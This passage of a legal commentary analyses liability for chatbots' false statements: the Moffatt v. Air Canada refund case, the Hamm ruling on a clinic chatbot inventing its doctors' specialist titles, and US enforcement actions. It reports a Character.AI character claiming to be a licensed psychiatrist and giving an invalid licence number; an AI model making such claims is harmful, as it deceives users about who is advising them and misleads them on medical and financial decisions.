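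Prior complaints would be even better evidence. Air Canada knew about the misleading answer by February 8, 2023. If it had left the answer in place and another passenger relied on it in March, that passenger could have used the airline's own e-mail to prove carelessness.

### Why Moffatt did not have to check the other page

The tribunal first had to decide whether Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer at all. It accepted Moffatt's statement that they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. Their behaviour supported this, as they had looked into the cost before booking, applied for the refund within a week and pursued it for months.

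It was harder to decide whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, because the chatbot's message included a link. Air Canada stressed that the link led to the correct information, according to Pinsent Masons, a British law firm. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

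This seems right when the same company makes two contradictory statements. A customer who reads both still does not know which one the airline will honour. The airline knows and can correct the error once for everybody, whereas a duty to check would require each customer to search for a contradiction they have no reason to suspect.

A better-prepared airline could have made a stronger defence by arguing that a short answer with a link to the full policy invites the reader to look up the details. The link was in the same message, and one click opened a page with an obvious title. The weakness in this argument is that the chatbot had named a deadline and a form, so a customer would see little need to look further.

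The tribunal did not say whether Moffatt opened the link. If Moffatt had read the page before booking, they would have known that it contradicted the chatbot and could have raised this on the phone that day. Relying on the chatbot alone would then have been much harder to justify.

Public knowledge about AI may also change the answer in future cases. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that you know to be unreliable. In November 2022 few airline customers had reason to think about this. Most people today have heard that chatbots make mistakes, but that gives a customer little reason to think a particular answer about a refund is wrong, especially when the airline has chosen the chatbot to answer such questions. A warning next to the chat window would strengthen the airline's argument, depending on the warning's wording and on consumer law.

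### How C$880 became C$650.88

Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the price of the two tickets and two bereavement fares at C$380 each. Air Canada disputed this only in general terms and produced no evidence of the real bereavement fare, although it was best placed to do so. The tribunal therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the C$380 figure.

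It did not accept that C$380 covered everything. The original tickets had included fixed charges and sales tax, and the tribunal found that bereavement tickets would have included them as well. Its method gives the following amounts in Canadian dollars:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare with charges and tax | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |
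| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 |

The tribunal awarded C$650.88, which is C$20 too little because it made two C$10 errors. It gave the total price of the two tickets as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and it overstated the reduced fare to Toronto. The first error also led it to wrongly correct Moffatt's arithmetic. Moffatt's final claim was C$880.36, which is C$229.48 more than the award. Charges and tax account for C$209.48 of the difference, and the tribunal's errors account for the rest.

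The tribunal added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, bringing the total to C$812.02. It refused to deduct a C$200 coupon that Air Canada had offered as a goodwill gesture, because Moffatt said they had not accepted it and the airline could not show otherwise. According to a database record cited by Popchanovska and colleagues, Air Canada said it would comply with the decision.

The tribunal measured Moffatt's loss as the price paid minus the market value of the flights, and treated the bereavement fare as that value. This measure is open to question, because tort damages should only undo the effect of the false statement. A last-minute seat to Toronto was presumably worth about what other passengers paid for it, in which case Moffatt received full value and lost nothing.

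The award makes more sense if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to apply for the reduced fare before flying. The tribunal did not find this, but it is likely, since Moffatt had asked about the discount before buying either ticket. In that case, the loss is the missed discount, which is roughly what Moffatt would also have received if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise.

### The same claim in England

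English judges have not yet decided whether a chatbot can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The fullest guidance is a legal statement of about 130 pages that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which *AI liability clarified?* describes as an industry-led initiative, published in July 2026. The taskforce's statements are not law, though an English judge has adopted its earlier statement on cryptoassets.

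The taskforce would probably have agreed with the tribunal that the chatbot's statement was Air Canada's own. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's view that a business may represent that the facilities on its website speak with its authority, and that a court would then probably treat a chatbot's answers as the business's own. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. A person who passes on text as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. This exception fits a general-purpose assistant better than an airline's chatbot answering questions about the airline's fares.

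English law has traditionally based the duty on whether the speaker took on responsibility for the statement and whether the other person reasonably relied on it. Wong would apply a six-step test that the UK Supreme Court set out in two cases in 2021, and expects the hardest step to be deciding which risks the duty covers. An airline chatbot that answers questions about fares exists partly to keep customers from paying the wrong price, so Moffatt's loss would fall within the duty. If the same chatbot gave a passenger tax advice, the airline could argue that it had never offered to protect anyone from tax mistakes.

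Wong expects judges not to let a general disclaimer remove a company's duty of care entirely, just as it would not remove the duty of a person who gives detailed legal advice for a fee. Wong also expects them not to hold a company responsible for every subject that a user can get its chatbot to discuss.

The taskforce differs from the Canadian tribunal on carelessness. According to Slaughter and May, it thinks judges should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the false output itself. An English claimant would therefore have to say more than Moffatt did about what the company did wrong. But staying silent would be risky for the company because, according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks courts may draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter.

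A customer who bought something from the company because of the false answer has an easier claim under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Once the customer proves that the company's false statement led them into the contract, the company must prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. In England, a customer in Moffatt's position could rely on this without explaining how the chatbot worked. The provision is awkward to apply to chatbots because probably nobody at the company held any belief about the particular answer, but this is a problem for the company, which has the burden of proof.

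An English court can also reduce damages when the claimant was partly at fault, so if it thought Moffatt should have opened the link, it would not have to reject the whole claim. Enyo Law reports that the taskforce considers such a reduction less likely for consumers than for commercial users.

### The same claim in the United States

American law varies by state, but many courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. It applies to someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The supplier is liable for financial loss only to people who justifiably relied on the information, and only if it meant to guide them or knew that the recipient would use the information to guide them.

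Some states are stricter about the duty of care. New York requires a special relationship close to that between contracting parties, and an ordinary sale between strangers usually does not create one. The Canadian tribunal's single sentence about a service provider and a consumer might not be enough to establish a duty there. American judges would probably also pay more attention to the chatbot's link, since they are often unsympathetic to a claimant who had the correct information and did not read it.

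The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 would probably bar an American passenger's negligence claim about a fare, because it prevents states from enforcing their own laws on an airline's prices, routes and services. The Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own promises, so an American passenger in Moffatt's position would do better to argue that the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract.

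The tort reaches further when someone is physically hurt. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) discusses a California case in which a school administrator sexually assaulted a student, who then sued the former employers who had recommended him. The court allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation even though she had never read the recommendations, because others had relied on them in placing him at her school. A customer who has only lost money cannot normally base a claim on someone else's reliance.

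### When the claim fails

Moffatt's claim would have failed on slightly different facts. If Moffatt had bought both tickets before asking the chatbot, its answer could not have caused the purchase. The claim would also have failed if the tribunal had believed that Moffatt would have gone to the funeral at any price, as many people would. By November 16 Moffatt had to get back to Vancouver somehow, but this did not weaken the claim for the ticket home, because on the tribunal's findings Moffatt was in Toronto only because of the first false answer.

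A customer also cannot recover anything if the false answer caused them no financial loss. If the last-minute fare had been no higher than the bereavement fare, Moffatt would have had a justified complaint but no damages. A claimant in Hangzhou, China, lost partly because they did not prove a loss. The time and annoyance of a dispute usually do not count as losses.

Relying on a chatbot's answer is unreasonable if the answer is implausible. An airline might well offer a refund within 90 days, and nothing in the chatbot's wording suggested a mistake. Relying on a promise of free flights for life would be unreasonable. It would also be unreasonable to rely on an answer obtained by deliberately tricking the chatbot, since the customer could hardly claim to have believed it.

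In theory, a careful company should also be able to win. Suppose an airline had tested its chatbot on hundreds of refund questions, kept its documents up to date and corrected errors within a day, but the chatbot still invented a rule for one customer. On the ordinary meaning of negligence, the customer would lose, even though the false statement was the airline's own and cost them money. A tribunal that reasoned as briefly as the one in *Moffatt* might still find for the customer, so it matters a great deal to companies that the tribunal did not explain its finding of carelessness.

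### Influence without binding force

The decision binds no other court, and the tribunal's limit for small claims is generally C$5,000. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, who started the e-mail discussion that Hoyle joined, thought the tribunal had analysed the problem "only rather superficially". *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a commentary on the case, asks whether the parties would have fought it differently if more than about C$900 had been at stake.

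If more money had been at stake, Air Canada might have brought its chatbot supplier into the case. The supplier would probably have blamed how the airline trained the system, and both would have had to produce the technical evidence that was missing from Moffatt's case. According to the commentary, Ontario courts have not decided whether such a supplier owes a duty to its customers' customers.

The tribunal did not rule on the effect of the airline's tariff. Air Canada described the terms but never produced them, so the tribunal held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. Another airline with suitable terms could still raise that defence, subject to consumer protection rules.

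British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed in August 2026 that passengers can bring flight claims to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, according to the tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*. The court disagreed with an October 2025 British Columbia Supreme Court ruling that claims over delays, cancellations and denied boarding belonged before the federal transport regulator. The appeal concerned the tribunal's powers, not chatbots, and did not change the reasoning in *Moffatt*.

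No well-known decision has since applied or distinguished *Moffatt*, though there may be little-noticed small-claims rulings that do. Wong describes it as apparently the only authority directly on the point. Lawyers outside Canada still use it as their starting point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (October 2026) used it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* to consider whether a South African company would be responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements.

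## Misleading commercial practices: the Hamm clinic chatbot case

Jake Moffatt had to prove carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. A consumer association that only wants a company to stop making a false statement does not have to prove any of these. In Germany it can sue under the law against misleading commercial practices, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did against the cosmetic clinic Aesthetify GmbH over its chatbot. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point on May 12, 2026.

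### The ban on misleading commercial practices

The rules come from the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state had to write into its own law. Germany did so mainly in its Act against Unfair Competition (UWG). Section 5 of that act bans misleading commercial practices and expressly covers deceptive information about the qualifications or status of a business.

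A claimant must show that the defendant performed a commercial act, that the act contained information likely to deceive, and that the deception could influence a consumer's decision. The UWG defines a commercial act as conduct that benefits a business and is directly connected with selling goods or services. Judges ask how an average, reasonably attentive consumer would understand the statement, so the claimant does not need a witness who believed it.

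Article 11 of the directive requires member states to let courts stop a misleading practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had given one customer a wrong answer about the period his bill covered. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this single answer was enough to count as a misleading practice, even though the company had not meant to mislead him and he could have found the right date himself. A chatbot's error about a refund or a doctor's title looks much the same to the customer, although in the Hungarian case nobody disputed that the answer came from the company.

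### Three questions about two doctors

Aesthetify offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors work there as doctors and call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick in public. According to DLA Piper, they are social media personalities with their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German term for a doctor who has completed recognised training in a specialty and passed an examination. On April 3, 2025, the clinic's chatbot gave these answers about them:

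| Question | Title the chatbot gave both doctors | Why it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery | The specialty exists, but neither doctor had qualified in it |
| Which specialist title do the two have? | Specialists in aesthetic medicine | No such specialist title exists |
| Are Rick and Nick specialists? | Specialists in aesthetic treatments | No such specialist title exists |

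All three of the chatbot's answers ended by asking whether the user would like an appointment, so the clinic could hardly deny that the answers were connected with selling its services.

A week later the association sent a warning letter, the usual first step in such disputes. It asked the clinic to sign a promise not to repeat the statements, backed by a contractual penalty, and to pay €260 for the letter. The clinic took the chatbot offline at once and then had it revised to include the instruction to answer neutrally and the filter on the word *Facharzt*. On April 23 the clinic admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it did not sign or pay. After a second deadline also passed, the association sued.

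In July 2025, while the chatbot case was pending, the Federal Court of Justice ruled against Aesthetify in another lawsuit by the same association. As BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025) reports, that case concerned before-and-after pictures of patients whose noses or chins the clinic had reshaped with injections.

The clinic lost even though its revised chatbot no longer gave the false answers. Under German law, a single violation creates a presumption that the company will repeat it, and normally only a signed promise with a penalty removes that presumption. The reason is that a company can undo a repair whenever it likes, for example when it changes supplier, whereas a signed promise continues to bind it. The rule still seems harsh on a company that has repaired its chatbot within days. Signing is also riskier for the operator of a language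 model than for the publisher of a brochure, because the operator cannot be sure that the model will not make the same claim in another form.

### Why the court rejected the autonomy argument

The clinic argued that the chatbot's answers were not its "conduct" and so fell outside the definition of a commercial act. It said the chatbot worked autonomously within the scope the clinic had set, calculating answers from probabilities without a human decision. The clinic also pointed out that the cause of the error was unknown, that its texts were accurate, and that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained the chatbot.

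The association replied that it could not know whether the technical claims were true. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the chatbot was autonomous and held that this did not change the outcome, so it did not need to decide whether the claims were true. The reasoning therefore also applies to other companies' chatbots, however they work.

The court first read the definition of conduct broadly enough to include the use of technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about an online generator of contract documents. The software assembled a contract from users' answers to a series of questions, without any employee taking part. The Federal Court of Justice had nevertheless treated producing the document as an act of the company behind the software.

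This precedent helps the association less than the Hamm court suggested. The Federal Court was interpreting the statute on who may provide legal services, not the UWG, and the generator's operator won that case on another ground. The generator also assembled its contracts from passages people had written beforehand, so someone had approved nearly every sentence, whereas nobody at Aesthetify had approved the statement that its directors were specialists in aesthetic treatments.

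The Hamm court acknowledged that the contract generator used prewritten passages while the chatbot generated text. It reasoned, however, that both programs handled individual requests without human involvement, and that the chatbot also drew on material supplied to it. The first reason is sounder. If the company behind the contract generator was responsible even though no human helped produce the individual contract, the clinic cannot be excused merely because no human decided on each chatbot answer. The second reason is weak because the false titles were not in the supplied material.

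The court found a human decision at an earlier point, when the clinic and its IT contractor decided to put this chatbot, configured in this way, on the clinic's website. The court also used the clinic's own description against it, reasoning that a company that sets the scope within which a chatbot works is giving it instructions. The clinic had later shown how effective those instructions could be. The court concluded that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communicating with potential patients and that the clinic had sufficient control over it. More generally, a chatbot's statements are its operator's commercial acts because the operator starts the system and has enough influence over it.

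This also explains why blaming the developer did not work. Section 8 of the UWG makes a business answer for violations by its employees and contractors, even if it did not know of them, so the clinic would also have gained little by comparing the chatbot to an employee. Writing about contract law in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Hacker describes AI agents as hybrids between people and tools, distinguishes several degrees of autonomy, and discusses applying by analogy the rule that makes a debtor liable for the fault of its helpers. That approach could matter when a claim depends on fault, but for an order to stop a misleading statement, the business is responsible whether a tool or a helper made it.

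The clinic next argued that it had breached no duty of care because it could not have foreseen the false answers. German unfair competition law imposes such a duty on companies that create a serious risk of violations by others. The standard example is an online marketplace whose sellers break the law. The marketplace must take reasonable steps against them but is not liable for every unlawful offer. The court held that the chatbot was not a third party in this sense. The clinic had committed the violation itself, so whether it had properly supervised someone else was irrelevant.

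The clinic also relied on the Federal Court of Justice's *Autocomplete* decision of 2013, which held that Google was liable for search terms it suggested as a user typed, where these violated a person's rights, only if it had breached its duty to check. The Hamm court replied that the decision dealt with "interferer" liability, which covers people who contribute to a violation without being its perpetrators. German courts no longer apply this form of liability to unfair commercial conduct, so the precedent did not help the clinic.

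Lawyers have mostly read the judgment as shifting the risk of hallucinations to operators. The law firm Härting calls that risk unpredictable because a company will often learn of a violation only after the chatbot has committed it. That is a fair description, but a company that responds to the first warning letter by signing the requested undertaking and paying will usually spend only a few hundred euros.

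### The duty of care the clinic would have breached anyway

The court also found that the clinic would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. Under that standard, a company must prevent a violation if it can and if the effort is reasonable given the size of the risk and the importance of the interests at stake.

The court thought specialist titles were an obvious thing for patients to ask about. The media have reported on botched cosmetic procedures for years, and people considering one want to know how well qualified the doctor is. The clinic evidently knew this, because its website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked there. The clinic denied advertising them in its first response to the lawsuit in July 2025 and admitted it only eight days before the hearing. The court added that healthcare businesses must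 meet especially strict standards.

From this it concluded that a conscientious operator would have expected patients to ask about the two directors, who were the public faces of the clinic, and would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The clinic was responsible for its contractor's lack of foresight as well as its own. The later changes had shown that the error was easy to prevent, so the clinic should have made them before launching the chatbot.

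This part of the judgment is the most useful for cases outside unfair competition law. A claimant in a negligence case has to identify what the company should have done differently, which the Canadian tribunal never explained in *Moffatt*. The Hamm court said the company should work out which questions its customers are most likely to ask and make sure the chatbot answers them correctly. An airline would have trouble denying that these include questions about refunds. It would have a better defence if the chatbot had invented something about a subject customers rarely raise.

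The court left open whether an operator is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. It considered the three questions in this case neutral. The third clearly was, but the second asked *which* specialist title the doctors had and so assumed that they had one. However, the chatbot had just said that they did, and an ordinary patient might well have asked the same thing. Companies will probably try to widen any such exception, since almost any question contains some assumption. A sensible limit would be to exclude answers that a user obtained by deliberately manipulating the chatbot, but keep the company liable for false answers to the honest but mistaken questions that customers ask every day.

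### What a later repair proves

The court inferred from the clinic's repair that the clinic controlled the chatbot and could easily have prevented the false answers, but these two inferences are not equally strong.

The inference about control is convincing, but the clinic's decision to switch the chatbot off when it received the warning letter is better evidence for it than the filter. The clinic could have done that from the first day, whether or not it knew about a particular error. If control depended on a successful repair, a company would be better off with a chatbot it could not correct, and that inability is a poor reason to excuse it.

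The inference about prevention is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight. Once the association had identified the false statement, the clinic needed to block only one word, but before the launch it faced an unlimited number of possible errors, such as those about prices, risks or opening times. The repair alone does not show that the clinic should have anticipated this error. The court supplied the missing reason in its separate finding that patients were bound to ask about specialist titles.

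The filter was also crude. If it suppresses the word *Facharzt* in every answer, the chatbot can no longer use the word even for a doctor who is one. The clinic could accept this because its website provides the same information. An airline could not block the word "refund" and still have a useful customer-service chatbot. For such a company, a simple test before launch is better evidence of what it could have done. Asking the clinic's chatbot the three questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick might well have revealed the problem in a few minutes, although a language model can answer correctly in a test and wrongly the next day.

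The judgment is unlikely to discourage many companies from repairing their chatbots for fear that judges will treat the repair as evidence against them, because a German company that left a known false statement online would make its position much worse. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence, but a judge may admit it to prove control or the feasibility of a precaution if the defendant disputes them. The Hamm court used the repair for roughly those two purposes.

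### Whether patients would have checked the answer

The clinic finally argued that the false titles could not have influenced patients, because they would distrust AI and check the doctor's accurate profile. The court answered that the clinic had not shown any general experience that patients behave this way, and that none existed. It said that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust the chatbot.

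The court cited no research on how far people trust chatbots, and its view may become less accurate as more people notice their mistakes. Its remark about the clinic's own choice does not have these weaknesses, because a company that offers a chatbot as a source of information is in a poor position to argue that nobody should take the information seriously.

In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that a consumer's relevant decisions include entering a shop as well as buying something there. By that standard, booking a consultation is also a relevant decision. This makes the profile less important than it seems, because a patient could have accepted the chatbot's offer of an appointment before opening one. Learning the truth later, in the waiting room, would not undo the false answer's influence on the booking.

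### What the association won

The court prohibited the clinic from using any of the three titles for its directors in the way the chatbot had. If the clinic culpably violates the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000, payable to the state, or its managing directors face up to six months' detention. The clinic also had to pay the €260, interest and the costs of the lawsuit.

The word "culpably" makes carelessness relevant at the enforcement stage. The association did not have to prove carelessness to get the order, so DLA Piper has good reason to speak of strict liability. But if the chatbot invents a specialist title again despite well-tested safeguards, the clinic may argue that it was not at fault and owes no fine. That argument would be hard to make because a court has already told the clinic to prevent this error. DLA Piper is less accurate when it says the two doctors were held responsible,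 since the defendant was their company.

Nobody received damages, and a misled patient could not have brought this claim, because the UWG reserves it for competitors, professional bodies and qualified associations. Since 2022, section 9 of the UWG has given consumers a separate claim for damages. A patient would have to show that the clinic was at least negligent, that the false title led them to book the treatment and that they lost money as a result. They would then be in much the same position as Moffatt, though the Hamm court's remarks on foreseeability would help them show negligence.

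### The appeal and other European cases

The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because, as CMS explains, the case depended on new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false information. It is less certain whether the clinic appealed. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that the case "remains on appeal", while CMS and Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, mentioned only the permission to appeal. The clinic had one month from receiving the full judgment to appeal, and that deadline had passed by December 2026. No decision by the Federal Court was known by then. In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article about the risks for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm judgment as the ruling that companies have to take into account.

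On appeal, the Federal Court would review the law but normally accept the lower court's findings of fact. It seems likely to uphold the broad reading of "conduct", because the directive defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or representation by a trader that is directly connected with promoting or selling a product. If the judges doubted whether the definition included an AI system's answers, they would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply throughout the European Union.

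No other European court is known to have ruled on a chatbot that misdescribed its own company's services. Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result under Switzerland's unfair competition statute, but such disputes are often too small to litigate. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes how a chatbot of the Swiss mobile provider GoMo caused a wrong bill and the company had to repay 44 francs after weeks of argument. Courts in Hamburg and Aachen have ruled against the operator of the chatbot Grok and against Google, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) and Schebitz's *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (2026). Both cases, like the one in Munich, concerned false statements about someone other than the defendant.

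## What regulators have done about false chatbot statements

Verbraucherzentrale NRW is a private association that had to go to court to stop the Hamm clinic's chatbot. In many countries, public authorities handle most of this enforcement. In the United States, these are mainly state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency.

Surveys of AI enforcement often mix cases about a company's false claims about its AI, such as advertising a chatbot as a lawyer, with cases about false statements that a chatbot generates for users. Most of the cases that authorities have completed are about advertising, but these are of limited help in a dispute like Jake Moffatt's, because a person wrote the advertisement and the company has no software to blame.

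| Case | Statement in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Company's advertised error rate | Settled, September 2024 |
| FTC and DoNotPay | Company's advertising of a "robot lawyer" | Settled, final order January 2025 |
| FTC and Workado | Company's advertised accuracy | Settled, 2025 |
| FTC and Rytr | Details that a writing tool invented for product reviews | Settled in 2024, but the FTC cancelled the order in December 2025 |
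| Pennsylvania and Character.AI | Chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor | Filed May 2026, no ruling known |
| Two privacy complaints against OpenAI | ChatGPT's false statements about individuals | Filed April 2024 and March 2025, no decision known |

No court has decided whether any of these statements broke the law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, told the FTC in March 2026 that none of the agency's consumer cases involving AI appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits.

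### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, a practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers acting reasonably and leaves them worse off, whether by a false statement, an omission or some other means. The test comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Most states have similar statutes.

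The answer Moffatt received would probably meet the FTC's test for deception. The chatbot made a representation about a refund, a reasonable traveller could believe it, and the price of a ticket affects the decision to buy. The FTC would not have to prove that the airline was careless or meant to deceive anyone, because the test depends on the statement's likely effect on consumers, and an order to stop protects future customers whatever the company intended.

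The company's state of mind matters more when the FTC seeks money. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the agency can usually obtain refunds for a deceptive practice only if a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. It also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. If a chatbot's false statement was an honest mistake, the company would therefore mainly risk an order governing its future conduct.

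The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. An advertiser can comply by testing the product before publishing the advertisement. The rule is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody reviews each answer before the customer reads it. The FTC is not known to have applied it to such answers.

### Cases about what companies said

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and did not employ lawyers to check its legal work. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay falsely advertised that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's e-mail address.

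DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the ABA Journal reported in *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on January 16, 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC did not have to show that any particular document or piece of advice from the chatbot was wrong, so a customer who lost a case because of a badly drafted letter could not use the order to prove that the letter was defective.

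In a similar case, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

The Texas case against Pieces Technologies dealt more directly with a chatbot's own errors, because the company had advertised how rarely its AI made them. Pieces sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. It claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate applied per summary, no more than about 54 should have contained a severe error.

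Texas called the error rates Pieces advertised "likely inaccurate" and said the company might have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In the settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what the rates meant or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, Healthcare Dive reported. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. Requiring an explanation was sensible because, as Pieces said, the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations, which makes an advertised rate of "severe" errors hard for a hospital to interpret.

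### Chatbots that pose as doctors and therapists

Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies is the clearest American enforcement case about a chatbot's own statements. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

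The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state sued under its Medical Practice Act, which bans unlicensed people from practising medicine or offering to do so. The act allows a court to stop the practice without proof that it injured anyone, so the state does not have to find a patient who believed Emilie. Governor Shapiro's office said it was seeking a preliminary injunction.

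Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit but said that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Those points would be directly relevant to a deception claim, which depends on what a reasonable user would believe. It is less clear that a disclaimer helps against a statute that bans offering to practise medicine.

The state accuses the company of practising medicine by allowing the character to pose as a doctor, so the court may not need to decide whether AI can practise medicine at all, a question Newsday says the case could raise. The harder issue is whether the character's claims can be attributed to the company, since a user created Emilie and the company could say that the psychiatrist was that user's idea. This argument is weaker for the licence number, which the company's model probably made up during the conversation.

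In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA tested companion and role-playing chatbots other than Character.AI's, and bots on five more websites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*). On some sites, however, the reporter had to enter a description that would produce a doctor. A company will argue that such a user asked for a fictional doctor and got one. That is a reasonable defence of a bot calling itself a doctor, but a user who then asks whether the licence is real has arguably stopped role-playing.

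Texas has also investigated Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Kentucky has sued the company under consumer law, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) says that case is about exposing minors to harm. No state is known to have sued over a chatbot that posed as a lawyer.

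Some legislatures regulate the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban makes an authority's case simpler because the authority can act even if everything the chatbot told the patient was true.

### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC came closest to a case about AI output in its 2024 action against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant. The agency alleged that the tool turned a few words from a user into a detailed product review, and that the details were unrelated to what the user had entered. Anyone who posted the review would probably mislead its readers. Rytr agreed to stop selling a review generator.

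In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its consent order against Rytr because the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". His reasoning does not obviously protect an airline whose chatbot misinforms a passenger, because the chatbot's answers go directly to the passenger, while Rytr's users had to decide to publish the reviews it generated.

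The same month, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI. In July 2026, the agency published a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and took comments until July 31. Under the draft, an AI company could be deceiving its users if it secretly steers answers towards an ideological aim while they expect accuracy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the draft creates no new legal obligations.

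The most important part of the draft for chatbot errors is an exception for wrong answers that result from real technical limits. According to Spencer Fane's summary, these answers do not violate Section 5 on their own, but a company could still be deceiving customers if it claims its system errs less often than it does. The FTC would therefore pursue a case like Pieces, but not one over the hallucinations themselves.

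Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the agency was departing from its past practice by distinguishing design decisions from technological errors. The objection is a good one, because the deception test has never required intent and a customer who buys the wrong ticket is equally misled whether the chatbot's answer came from a design decision or a random error.

The exception may be narrower than it looks. The FTC describes its draft as a policy for companies that *market* AI systems, whereas an airline markets flights. Users of a general chatbot may know that such products make mistakes, but an airline's customers expect it to know its own refund rules. Under the draft, the FTC could therefore still treat a false answer about the airline's fares as an ordinary misstatement of price, although it has given no sign that it plans to.

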